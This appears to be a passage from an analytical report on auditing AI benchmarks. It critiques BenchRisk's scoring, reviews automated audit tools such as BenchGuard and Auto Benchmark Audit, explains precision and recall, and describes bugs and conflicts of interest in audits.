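| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 | 11 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 | 11 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 | 5 |

Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI scored above 28 for longevity, and six benchmarks scored 0. McGregor and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the creators' goals. Most creators were academics, whose conferences strongly encourage them to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results. AILuminate was meant to inform business decisions, and the private version of ARC-AGI was the basis for competitions, so the creators of both had reasons to keep the tasks secret.

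Comprehensiveness was another weak point, where sixteen benchmarks had no mitigation for defining their task too broadly to cover properly. Consistency was among the stronger dimensions, and all but eight benchmarks had some protection against a poor grader. Many creators reported uncertainty, but only AILuminate's creators earned points for studying how potential users understood its results.

A benchmark's minimum score can matter more than its mean because strength in one dimension often can't make up for weakness in another. WinoGrande has a respectable mean of 51 and the highest consistency score in the table, but if a new model had trained on the public answers, its scores would be consistently inflated and of little use to a buyer. AILuminate's lowest dimension score is as high as WinoGrande's mean.

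However, longevity is the lowest-scoring dimension for 21 of the 26 benchmarks, so the minimum mostly shows how exposed a benchmark's tasks are. A developer who built a small model from known data and wants to compare two training methods may not care about this exposure. They should look at the dimensions that matter for their decision.

Even a dimension's score can hide a serious gap. Suppose correctness had ten failure modes of equal severity, and a benchmark's creators had eliminated nine of them but done nothing about wrong answer keys. The benchmark would score 90 for correctness and could still give every good model a failing score. An auditor should read the list of unmitigated failures before quoting any total.

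### Agreement between raters

The five team members who separately rated BBQ all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. One rater disagreed with the rest on 33, and two did on the other 46.

The team summarised this with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The five raters were unanimous on 117 of the 196 judgements, split four to one on 33, and split three to two on 46. Five raters form ten pairs, of which all ten agree when the raters are unanimous, six agree when one dissents, and four agree when two do. Observed agreement is therefore (117 × 10 + 33 × 6 + 46 × 4) / 1,960, or 79%. Some agreement would occur by chance, since raters who mostly answered "no" would often agree even without reading anything. The reported kappa of 0.53 implies chance agreement of about 56%, as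 expected if the raters answered "yes" roughly a third or two-thirds of the time. Their agreement was a little over halfway from chance to perfect, which McGregor and colleagues call "moderate".

The published scores may be more consistent than this, because two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed. The team also found that a majority vote of the five raters was generally closer to the judgement of one of BBQ's authors, except on intelligibility. They concluded that the intelligibility criteria need more work.

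All five raters had helped develop BenchRisk, so outsiders might agree less. They rated only one benchmark. They also judged only whether its creators had adopted each mitigation, so the experiment doesn't show whether different experts would choose similar severities. A three-point gap, such as the one between the means for GPQA and MMLU, is probably too small to be meaningful.

### Objections to BenchRisk

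The severities and the effects of the mitigations are expert guesses. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this but say that risk assessors in many industries work this way, and that anyone can propose changes through a public registry. This is a reasonable start, but a community can agree on a wrong number. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also defines risk as severity times likelihood, but recommends calibrated probabilities, which means, for example, that about 30% of the failures given a 30% likelihood happen.

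Auditors could base such estimates on counts of failures instead of guesses, as *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) shows. It checked cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 failure modes and found 34 failures among 120 combinations of benchmark and failure mode, or 28%. It measured the effects of failures separately, for example by scoring the same questions in two ways. The 28% doesn't refute BenchRisk's starting likelihood of 1, because that value is a deliberate worst case and BenchRisk uses different failure modes.

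BenchRisk multiplies the mitigations' effects, which assumes they work independently. If one mitigation cuts the likelihood by 0.7 and another by 0.5, the formula leaves 15% of the original risk. But if the second only prevents leaks that the first would have prevented anyway, 30% remains, and BenchRisk has understated the risk by half. One practice may also earn points twice. The paper treats failure mode 25 as a correctness problem in its worked example, but uses it in the results section to explain AILuminate's high longevity score.

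The list of failure modes is also likely to favour AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues started with problems found in an earlier version of that benchmark, and the fixes became mitigations. AILuminate's creators then set out to solve the same problems, so BenchRisk partly rates AILuminate on fixes for problems in its own earlier version. At least four of BenchRisk's 11 authors also co-wrote *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025).

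McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the list may favor early benchmarks because it covers their mitigations more fully, but argue that these benchmarks may also be at a disadvantage because the team looked harder for their faults. The earlier version of AILuminate averaged only 41, so its place at the start of the list didn't guarantee a high score.

Three benchmark teams, apparently including AILuminate's, supplied their own scores, which the BenchRisk team then confirmed. The BenchRisk team scored the other benchmarks from public documents alone, which probably lowered those scores. AILuminate may well deserve first place, but its 13-point lead over ARC-AGI is partly due to its scorers having better information.

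Secrecy earns points too, although it prevents outsiders from checking the questions and answers. McGregor and colleagues reply that benchmarks meant for real-world decisions should guard against misuse, but that they don't want every benchmark to become secret. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, McGregor suggests continually generating new test data instead of protecting old data. A benchmark can also publish part of its material. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. If the operators divided the prompts at random, an auditor could estimate the fault rate of the private ones by reviewing a sample of the public ones.

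There is still little evidence that high longevity scores predict a longer useful life. The BenchRisk team compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks and found the slowest progress on the private version of ARC-AGI, but they concede that seven benchmarks are far too few. Progress may also have been slow simply because the puzzles were harder for the models of the time.

### Why other ratings differ

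McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between BenchRisk's scores and those of BetterBench, the checklist of good practices. This is a little surprising, because they had added 19 of BetterBench's practices to their own list of mitigations. They attribute the result to the two schemes measuring different things. BenchRisk accounts for developers who exploit a benchmark, users who don't read the documentation and safety-critical decisions. Publishing test data also raises a benchmark's BetterBench score but can lower its BenchRisk score.

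They also call the two sets of scores independent, which is too strong. If 16 benchmarks appeared in both sets, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have been missed. But the schemes can give different impressions. GPQA's BetterBench score is twice MMLU's, while their BenchRisk means are 43 and 40. GPQA did much better than MMLU on correctness and much worse on consistency, and these differences nearly cancel out in the mean.

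A rating based on models' scores can differ even more. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using the technical reports of 117 models. Its rating combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room it leaves for improvement, and how many capable models have reported scores on it. GSM8K ranked 140th, and Humanity's Last Exam ranked first, although BenchRisk gave it a mean score of only 40.

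The index doesn't check whether a benchmark's answer key is correct, and errors in the key can improve the benchmark's rating. Even a perfect model would be marked wrong on the affected questions, so the benchmark would seem to leave more room for improvement than it does. A research team could use the index to choose a test that current models haven't mastered, but it would still need to check the answer key.

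### Changes since publication

BenchRisk's scores seem to have changed little since 2025. In June 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page still listed 26 benchmarks, 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations. The page hides the benchmarks' names, but when both sets of averages are ranked from highest to lowest, each average on the page is within about one point of its counterpart calculated from the paper's dimension scores, means and minimums.

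In the podcast, host Jacob Haimes doubted that many creators would score their own benchmarks, because they almost never use existing reporting frameworks. McGregor replied that BenchRisk is for the few benchmarks that aim to inform real decisions, and that the team would score more benchmarks itself, prioritizing those that developers cite when they release models.

AILuminate has changed since version 1.0. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a family of benchmarks, with one for general safety, another for attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and work under way on AI agents. BenchRisk's mean of 74 applies to version 1.0, not the newer tests.

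### A model verdict

BenchRisk is most useful as a list of questions, since its scores don't show whether a benchmark supports a particular decision. To judge that, an auditor can use four ratings: "supported", "supported with limits", "contradicted" and "undetermined". "Undetermined" applies when the evidence is too weak or too mixed to decide.

Suppose a textbook publisher wants to choose between models A and B on the basis of the pencil benchmark. The verdict might read:

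| Part | Verdict on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use | Choosing a model to solve short arithmetic word problems in English |
| Claim | Model A solves more of these problems than model B |
| Rating | Supported with limits |
| Evidence for | A leads by 2.0 points on the 1,000 tasks (±1.5). Reviewers checked all 60 tasks on which the models differed and removed 5 faulty ones, leaving a lead of 1.9 points. On 500 new problems written by the auditor, A leads by 2.8 points (±2.5) |
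| Evidence against or missing | Reviewers found faults in 4% of a random sample of 200 tasks. The operators refused to show their access logs |
| Limits | The size of the lead is uncertain. The auditor did not test tutoring, other languages or longer problems |
| Confidence | 90% that A will solve more of the publisher's problems |
| Expiry | 3 June 2027, or earlier if either model, the tasks or the grader changes |

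The refusal matters less because A still did better on the auditor's new problems, which neither model could have seen. If the case had depended on the operators' word that no developer had the answers, the claim would have been rated "undetermined". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, based partly on how much the auditors rely on what the company tells them. Benchmark auditors should be equally clear about how much their verdict relies on what they were told.

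The test results alone might justify more than 90% confidence. The auditor has lowered the figure because the publisher's set of problems may differ from the benchmark's, and the publisher's software may use a different prompt. A percentage also lets others check the auditor's judgement later, since about 18 of every 20 verdicts given with 90% confidence should turn out to be right.

The six-month limit is a judgement about how soon developers are likely to update the models. If model B's developer releases a new version in March, the verdict expires that day, and the publisher needs at least a new comparison on the same tasks. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the review of the answer key unless the tasks or key change.

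## Checking the audit itself

The verdict on the pencil benchmark relies on reviewers, who found faults in 4% of a sample of tasks. They may call a sound task broken (a false alarm) or overlook a broken one (a miss).

### Precision and recall

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 pencil tasks are broken and an auditor flags 50:

| | Broken | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 940 | 950 |

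Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are really broken, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of broken tasks that the auditor flagged, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Together they turn the share of flagged tasks into an estimate of the share that are broken:

share broken = share flagged × precision / recall

In the example, this gives 5% × 0.60 / 0.75 = 4%. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses.

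Precision on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. If the same auditor checked 1,000 tasks, only 10 of them broken, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on sound tasks, they would flag about 8 broken tasks and 21 sound ones. Their precision would fall from 60% to about 27%.

An auditor's precision is easier to measure than its recall, because measuring precision only requires reviewing the flagged tasks. Measuring recall also requires knowing which broken tasks the auditor missed. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the tasks that its filter had flagged, so they give no estimate of the filter's recall.

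An auditor can also flag a broken task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a test of auditing tools in which counting any flag on a broken task as a success overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points.

### BenchGuard

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced BenchGuard, a tool that uses a language model to compare four parts of each task: the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment. The model receives all four in one prompt. It identifies what the instructions require, then checks in turn whether the solution meets those requirements, whether the script tests for them, whether the instructions omit anything essential, and whether the environment has the right files and software. It then merges findings that a single fix would resolve and gives each a severity, a confidence score and the lines of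 code that support it. People make the final decision, partly because the confidence scores aren't calibrated.

The team first tried BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine specialists had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects, and the creators confirmed all of them. Two of the defects could be found only by comparing different parts of the task. In one, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution read another. In the other, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script searched for their ordinary names.

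These confirmations show that BenchGuard finds real defects, but not what share of them it finds, because the list came from its own audit. BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allowed a better test of recall because experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five language models together identified 20 of them (83.3%), while the best single model identified only 13 (54.2%).

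With so few issues, the 95% interval for the combined figure runs from about 64% to 93%. The result also depends on the AI judge that decided whether each finding and expert revision described the same problem. With two other judge models, the total was 19 and 17 instead of 20. The team checked the matches behind the headline figure by hand and found no mistakes.

Using five models produced many more findings to check. They reported 383 on the 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 272 of those matched no expert revision. Most of the 272 were minor, such as complaints about grading with no evidence of a wrong score, or objections to defensible scientific choices. But 24 findings, in five tasks, looked like serious contradictions. In one of these tasks, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this and the experts had not, so an unmatched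 finding isn't always a false alarm. Accepting only findings shared by at least three models would have left fewer to check but lowered recall to 46%.

The five-model audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes, excluding the time people spent on the findings. The team sorted all the unmatched findings in under an hour.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

A month later, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) described a tool for auditing many kinds of benchmark. One AI agent downloads a benchmark's code and data and writes a record for each task in a uniform format, with links to the instructions, answer, grader and other files. A second agent opens those files and looks for faults in the instructions, environment or grading. It judges whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given the instructions, could produce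 a solution that passes. An issue is "major" if no amount of expertise would make up for it, and "minor" if a competent person could work around it with effort. Each finding includes evidence and a suggested fix.

The team used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually sampling a few hundred tasks from each large benchmark. The model flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. Auditing cost about $0.60 per task, which implies a total of roughly $20,000.

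The rate of major issues was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%). About half of the safety findings concerned grading. The team attributes this to complicated graders, such as AI judges and long scoring guides.

The safety figure is less reliable than it seems because two of the 22 "safety" benchmarks, BenchRisk and BenchmarkCards, aren't benchmarks. BenchmarkCards, for example, is a format for documenting them. The tool flagged major issues in 26 of 27 BenchRisk entries and 197 of 200 BenchmarkCards entries. Without these two, the rate falls to 38.7%, which is still high. The rate also varies widely among safety benchmarks, with 3% for SAGE-Eval and 88% for SeCodePLT, so a buyer can't use the average to judge a particular one.

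#### How the team checked it

The Auto Benchmark Audit team compared the tool's findings with fixes that maintainers had made independently, with the two sets of known errors from the BenchGuard study, and with its own manual review. Under the strict standard, a finding had to identify the same underlying problem:

| Check | Material | Result under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' fixes | 21 issues in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Found 14 (67%) |
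| Known errors | 24 issues in BixBench | Found 15 (63%) |
| Known errors | 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench | Found 10 (83%) |
| Manual review | 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks | 73% correct |
| Manual review | 30 minor findings from the same 12 | 63% correct |
| Manual review | 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified | 92% correct |

The first three rows measure recall and the last three measure precision. Counting partly correct findings as correct raises precision on the 56 major findings to 91%. An appendix to the paper gives the number of findings as 54, but 56 is probably right, because 41 of 56 is 73% and no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%.

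One correct finding was an error in the answer key for a question about a Fra Angelico painting. He painted it for a convent, not for the royal palace given in the key. The reviewers rejected another finding, in which the tool flagged a task for accepting only a link to someone's personal copy of an AI model.

The maintainers' fixes are the strongest of the three checks, because the maintainers had no reason to make this tool look good. But Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to propose defects for the maintainers to review, and two AI auditors may overlook the same faults. The tool's recall among all the faults in Terminal-Bench could therefore be lower than 67%.

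The recall tests also differed from the main audit. They used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and for Terminal-Bench the tool could read logs of agents attempting the tasks. In the main audit, the tool read only the tasks themselves. It found major issues in just 5 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and 21 of SWE-bench Verified's 500, whereas OpenAI had found serious flaws in at least 82 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Part of the difference comes from a stricter definition of "major", but even with minor issues included, the tool flagged only 57 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so the main audit probably missed many flaws.

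#### Why 25.7% × 0.73 is only a rough guide

The 25.7% of tasks with major issues and the 73% precision are not well matched, so multiplying them gives only a reasonable first guess, about 19%, at the share of benchmark tasks with major faults.

The 73% applies to individual findings, unlike the 25.7%, which applies to tasks. The tool reported 14,024 major findings on 8,819 tasks, and a task with several findings is broken if any one of them is correct. If two findings on a task each have a 73% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the task has a 93% chance of being broken.

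The 56 findings are also a small sample from unrepresentative benchmarks. The 95% interval for the tool's precision runs from about 60% to 83%, which would put the answer between 15% and 21%. The findings came from 12 benchmarks that leading AI companies report. None of these tests safety or medicine, the two areas with the most flags, so the tool's precision in those areas is unknown.

Finally, the multiplication doesn't account for faults the tool missed. If the tool found only 67% of the major faults, dividing by 0.67 would raise the estimate from 19% to 28%, which is higher than the original figure. The audit is good evidence that faults are common across benchmarks, but the exact rate is uncertain and could be higher or lower than the original figure.

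### When removing flagged tasks raises scores

Auto Benchmark Audit also removed every task with a major or minor flag and recalculated the leaderboards, this time using flags from audits that included agents' logs. Average scores rose by 9.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores can rise even when every flag is wrong, so these increases don't prove that broken tasks had been lowering the models' scores.

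Suppose the pencil benchmark has no broken tasks. A model passes 95% of its 800 easy tasks and half of its 200 hard ones, for a score of 86%. An auditor mistakes difficulty for bad design and flags 100 of the hard tasks, half of which the model passed. Without them, the model passes 810 of 900 tasks, and its score rises to 90% only because the benchmark is easier.

Logs could make this worse, because an auditor who sees a model fail may look harder for a fault in the task. The team checked for this bias and found that, on most benchmarks, the log-based audit also flagged many tasks that the agent passed. The audit therefore did not flag only failures, but it might still flag hard tasks too often.

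A better control is to remove the same number of unflagged tasks of equal difficulty. If scores rise just as much, the flags only track difficulty. The auditor can't use models' pass rates to measure difficulty, because removing tasks with the same pass rates would raise the average score by the same amount whether or not the flags were right. The auditor can instead use estimates of how long each task should take, made by people who haven't seen the results.

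The most direct way to check an audit is to repair the flagged tasks and regrade the stored responses. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* did this for software tests that reject valid solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the task descriptions and tests without seeing any model's results. The 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests both models classified as too strict were flagged. At every level of difficulty, the leading agents' success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on the flagged tasks than on the others.

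Claude then loosened the tests on the flagged tasks, and 61% of the regraded solutions that had failed now passed. Loosening a test can also let bad code through, so the study applied the same procedure to tasks that neither model had flagged, where only 29% passed. The difference is good evidence that many of the flagged tests had been too strict.

The study also measured its error rates on 206 tasks whose status was already known. The two models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. The 4% rate would probably be higher on ordinary tasks, because the sound ones were unusually clear cases. Three human annotators had found no problem with them, and at least 90% of the top entries had passed them.

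### Five failures in one audit

People can read an auditor's flags and disagree with them, but a bug in the audit's own software is harder to notice because it can produce a believable number. In *Auditing the Audit* (July 2026), Li and colleagues described five such failures in their own audit of safety benchmarks.

Their method was to alter questions and measure how much the scores changed. Altering the format or wording should make little difference, while altering the property being tested usually should. They divided the second effect by the larger of the two surface effects, so a high ratio looked like good news for the benchmark. These failures distorted the results:

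| Failure | Example | What a reader would have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Edits never reached the scorer | New labels for the answer options went into a field that the scoring code didn't read | Format has no effect on the model |
| The extractor missed answers | It parsed only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and marked the rest wrong | The model knows less than it does |
| The scoring broke the benchmark's rules | The code counted the more stereotyped sentence in each CrowS-Pairs pair as correct | A model that scored 99% is very fair, when it had nearly always preferred the stereotype |
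| The error bars ignored pairing | The code resampled original and altered questions separately | The uncertainty is larger or smaller than it is |
| The ratio didn't suit the benchmark | On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the demographic group changes | The benchmark is broken, when the model may simply be fair |

The edits to the answer labels failed on every question in TruthfulQA and BBQ. An automatic check had put the failure rate at no more than 2% because it examined a different prompt-building file from the one the scorer used. The team had repaired the file that the check examined but not the scorer's file.

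Another bug appeared during the repairs. For ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise toxic text, the new code requested the model's 50 most probable next words or word fragments. Usually neither of the two answers was among them, so the code fell back on the more common label every time. Changes to format and wording then seemed to have zero effect, while changing the correct label still moved the score by 0.2. The formula replaces a zero denominator with 0.01, so the ratio would have been 20, an apparently excellent result. The team found the bug only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

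This is one small case study, with two 7-billion-parameter models and 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. It shows that such bugs happen, but not how often they affect other audits. The evidence for the pairing failure is weaker than the rest because it comes from a model that the team later dropped. The study was designed so that no result could count as confirmatory, so it is not a finding against the five benchmarks.

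Other teams have made similar mistakes. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged 12 statements in a collection of formal mathematics. Four were false alarms because the team had incorrectly connected the checker to the project's data.

### Safeguards

Auditors can plant known errors to measure recall, as with the answer keys, but they should also include untouched tasks to measure false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers caught nearly every flaw planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. Planted errors may also be too easy to find. The same paper cites a study of real errors in scientific manuscripts, in which no model found more than about 21%, although manuscripts are different material from scripts. Auditors can largely avoid planting errors that are too easy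 by restoring ones that maintainers have already fixed.

**Blind review.** Reviewers should judge a task before they see the tool's argument, just as they should solve it before they see the answer key. The auditor can give them an unlabeled mix of flagged and unflagged tasks, so that they also check whether the tool was right not to flag a task. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, two people reviewed 50 decisions by an AI verifier, drawn from every type of outcome, and confirmed 46. *CodeAssay* (2026) sent disputes to a third person who had neither written nor audited the task. Even careful reviewers will still disagree sometimes, as BenchRisk's raters did.

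Auditors can replace some of this judgement with a demonstration when the fault is in a grader. *Veritas* (2026) used one AI agent to look for defects and another to try to refute them, then counted only defects that the team could demonstrate by running an answer through the real grader. By this standard, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Someone still has to decide which answers are correct, which is hard when the instructions are vague.

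Auditors should publish the evidence for each finding so that others can check it. The Auto Benchmark Audit team promised to release every finding with its supporting files. It also warned that a developer could inflate a score by selectively excluding flagged tasks, so auditors should set the exclusion rule before calculating new scores. Li and colleagues propose adding a log of the audit's own bugs that records the misleading result each one produced, how the team found it, whether a repair had introduced it, and how much the numbers changed afterwards.

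**The benchmark's creators get a right of reply.** The auditor sends them the findings before publication, sets a deadline and publishes their answer, but doesn't let them veto the report. Creators may know something that changes a finding. For example, the samples missing from the BixBench solution may have been dropped for a sound scientific reason, and the fault would then be that the instructions don't mention it. When BenchGuard's team audited ProgramBench, it reported 114 likely problems in 45 of 200 tasks. The maintainers confirmed some and were still sorting through the others, so Tu and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary. Creators also have a reason to deny faults, so they too need evidence when they reject a finding.

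Readers of an audit need to know what interests the auditors have. Four of BenchGuard's six authors list an affiliation with Phylo, the company that published the expert revisions against which they tested their tool. An outside team's test would be more convincing, though the affiliation doesn't make the 83.3% wrong. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro when a competitor led the leaderboard. In July 2026, an independent auditor sought up to $75,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, to audit 100 benchmarks, and claimed to have shown that at least 15% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were defective. Someone who raises money by finding defects has a reason to find more of them. This auditor also promised to use checks that anyone can rerun, offer a right of reply and publish audits that find nothing wrong, all of which help to offset that incentive.

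The choice of AI auditor can also create a conflict of interest. Auto Benchmark Audit used a Claude model to judge benchmarks on which Claude competes, and *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites evidence that AI judges favour their own work. A model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer may also mark the correct answer key as an error. Using models from two competing companies, as *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* did, reduces this risk, except where both models make the same mistake. An audit report should therefore name the models used, disclose the auditors' employers, funders and stakes in the systems being ranked, and state whether anyone's pay depended on the result.
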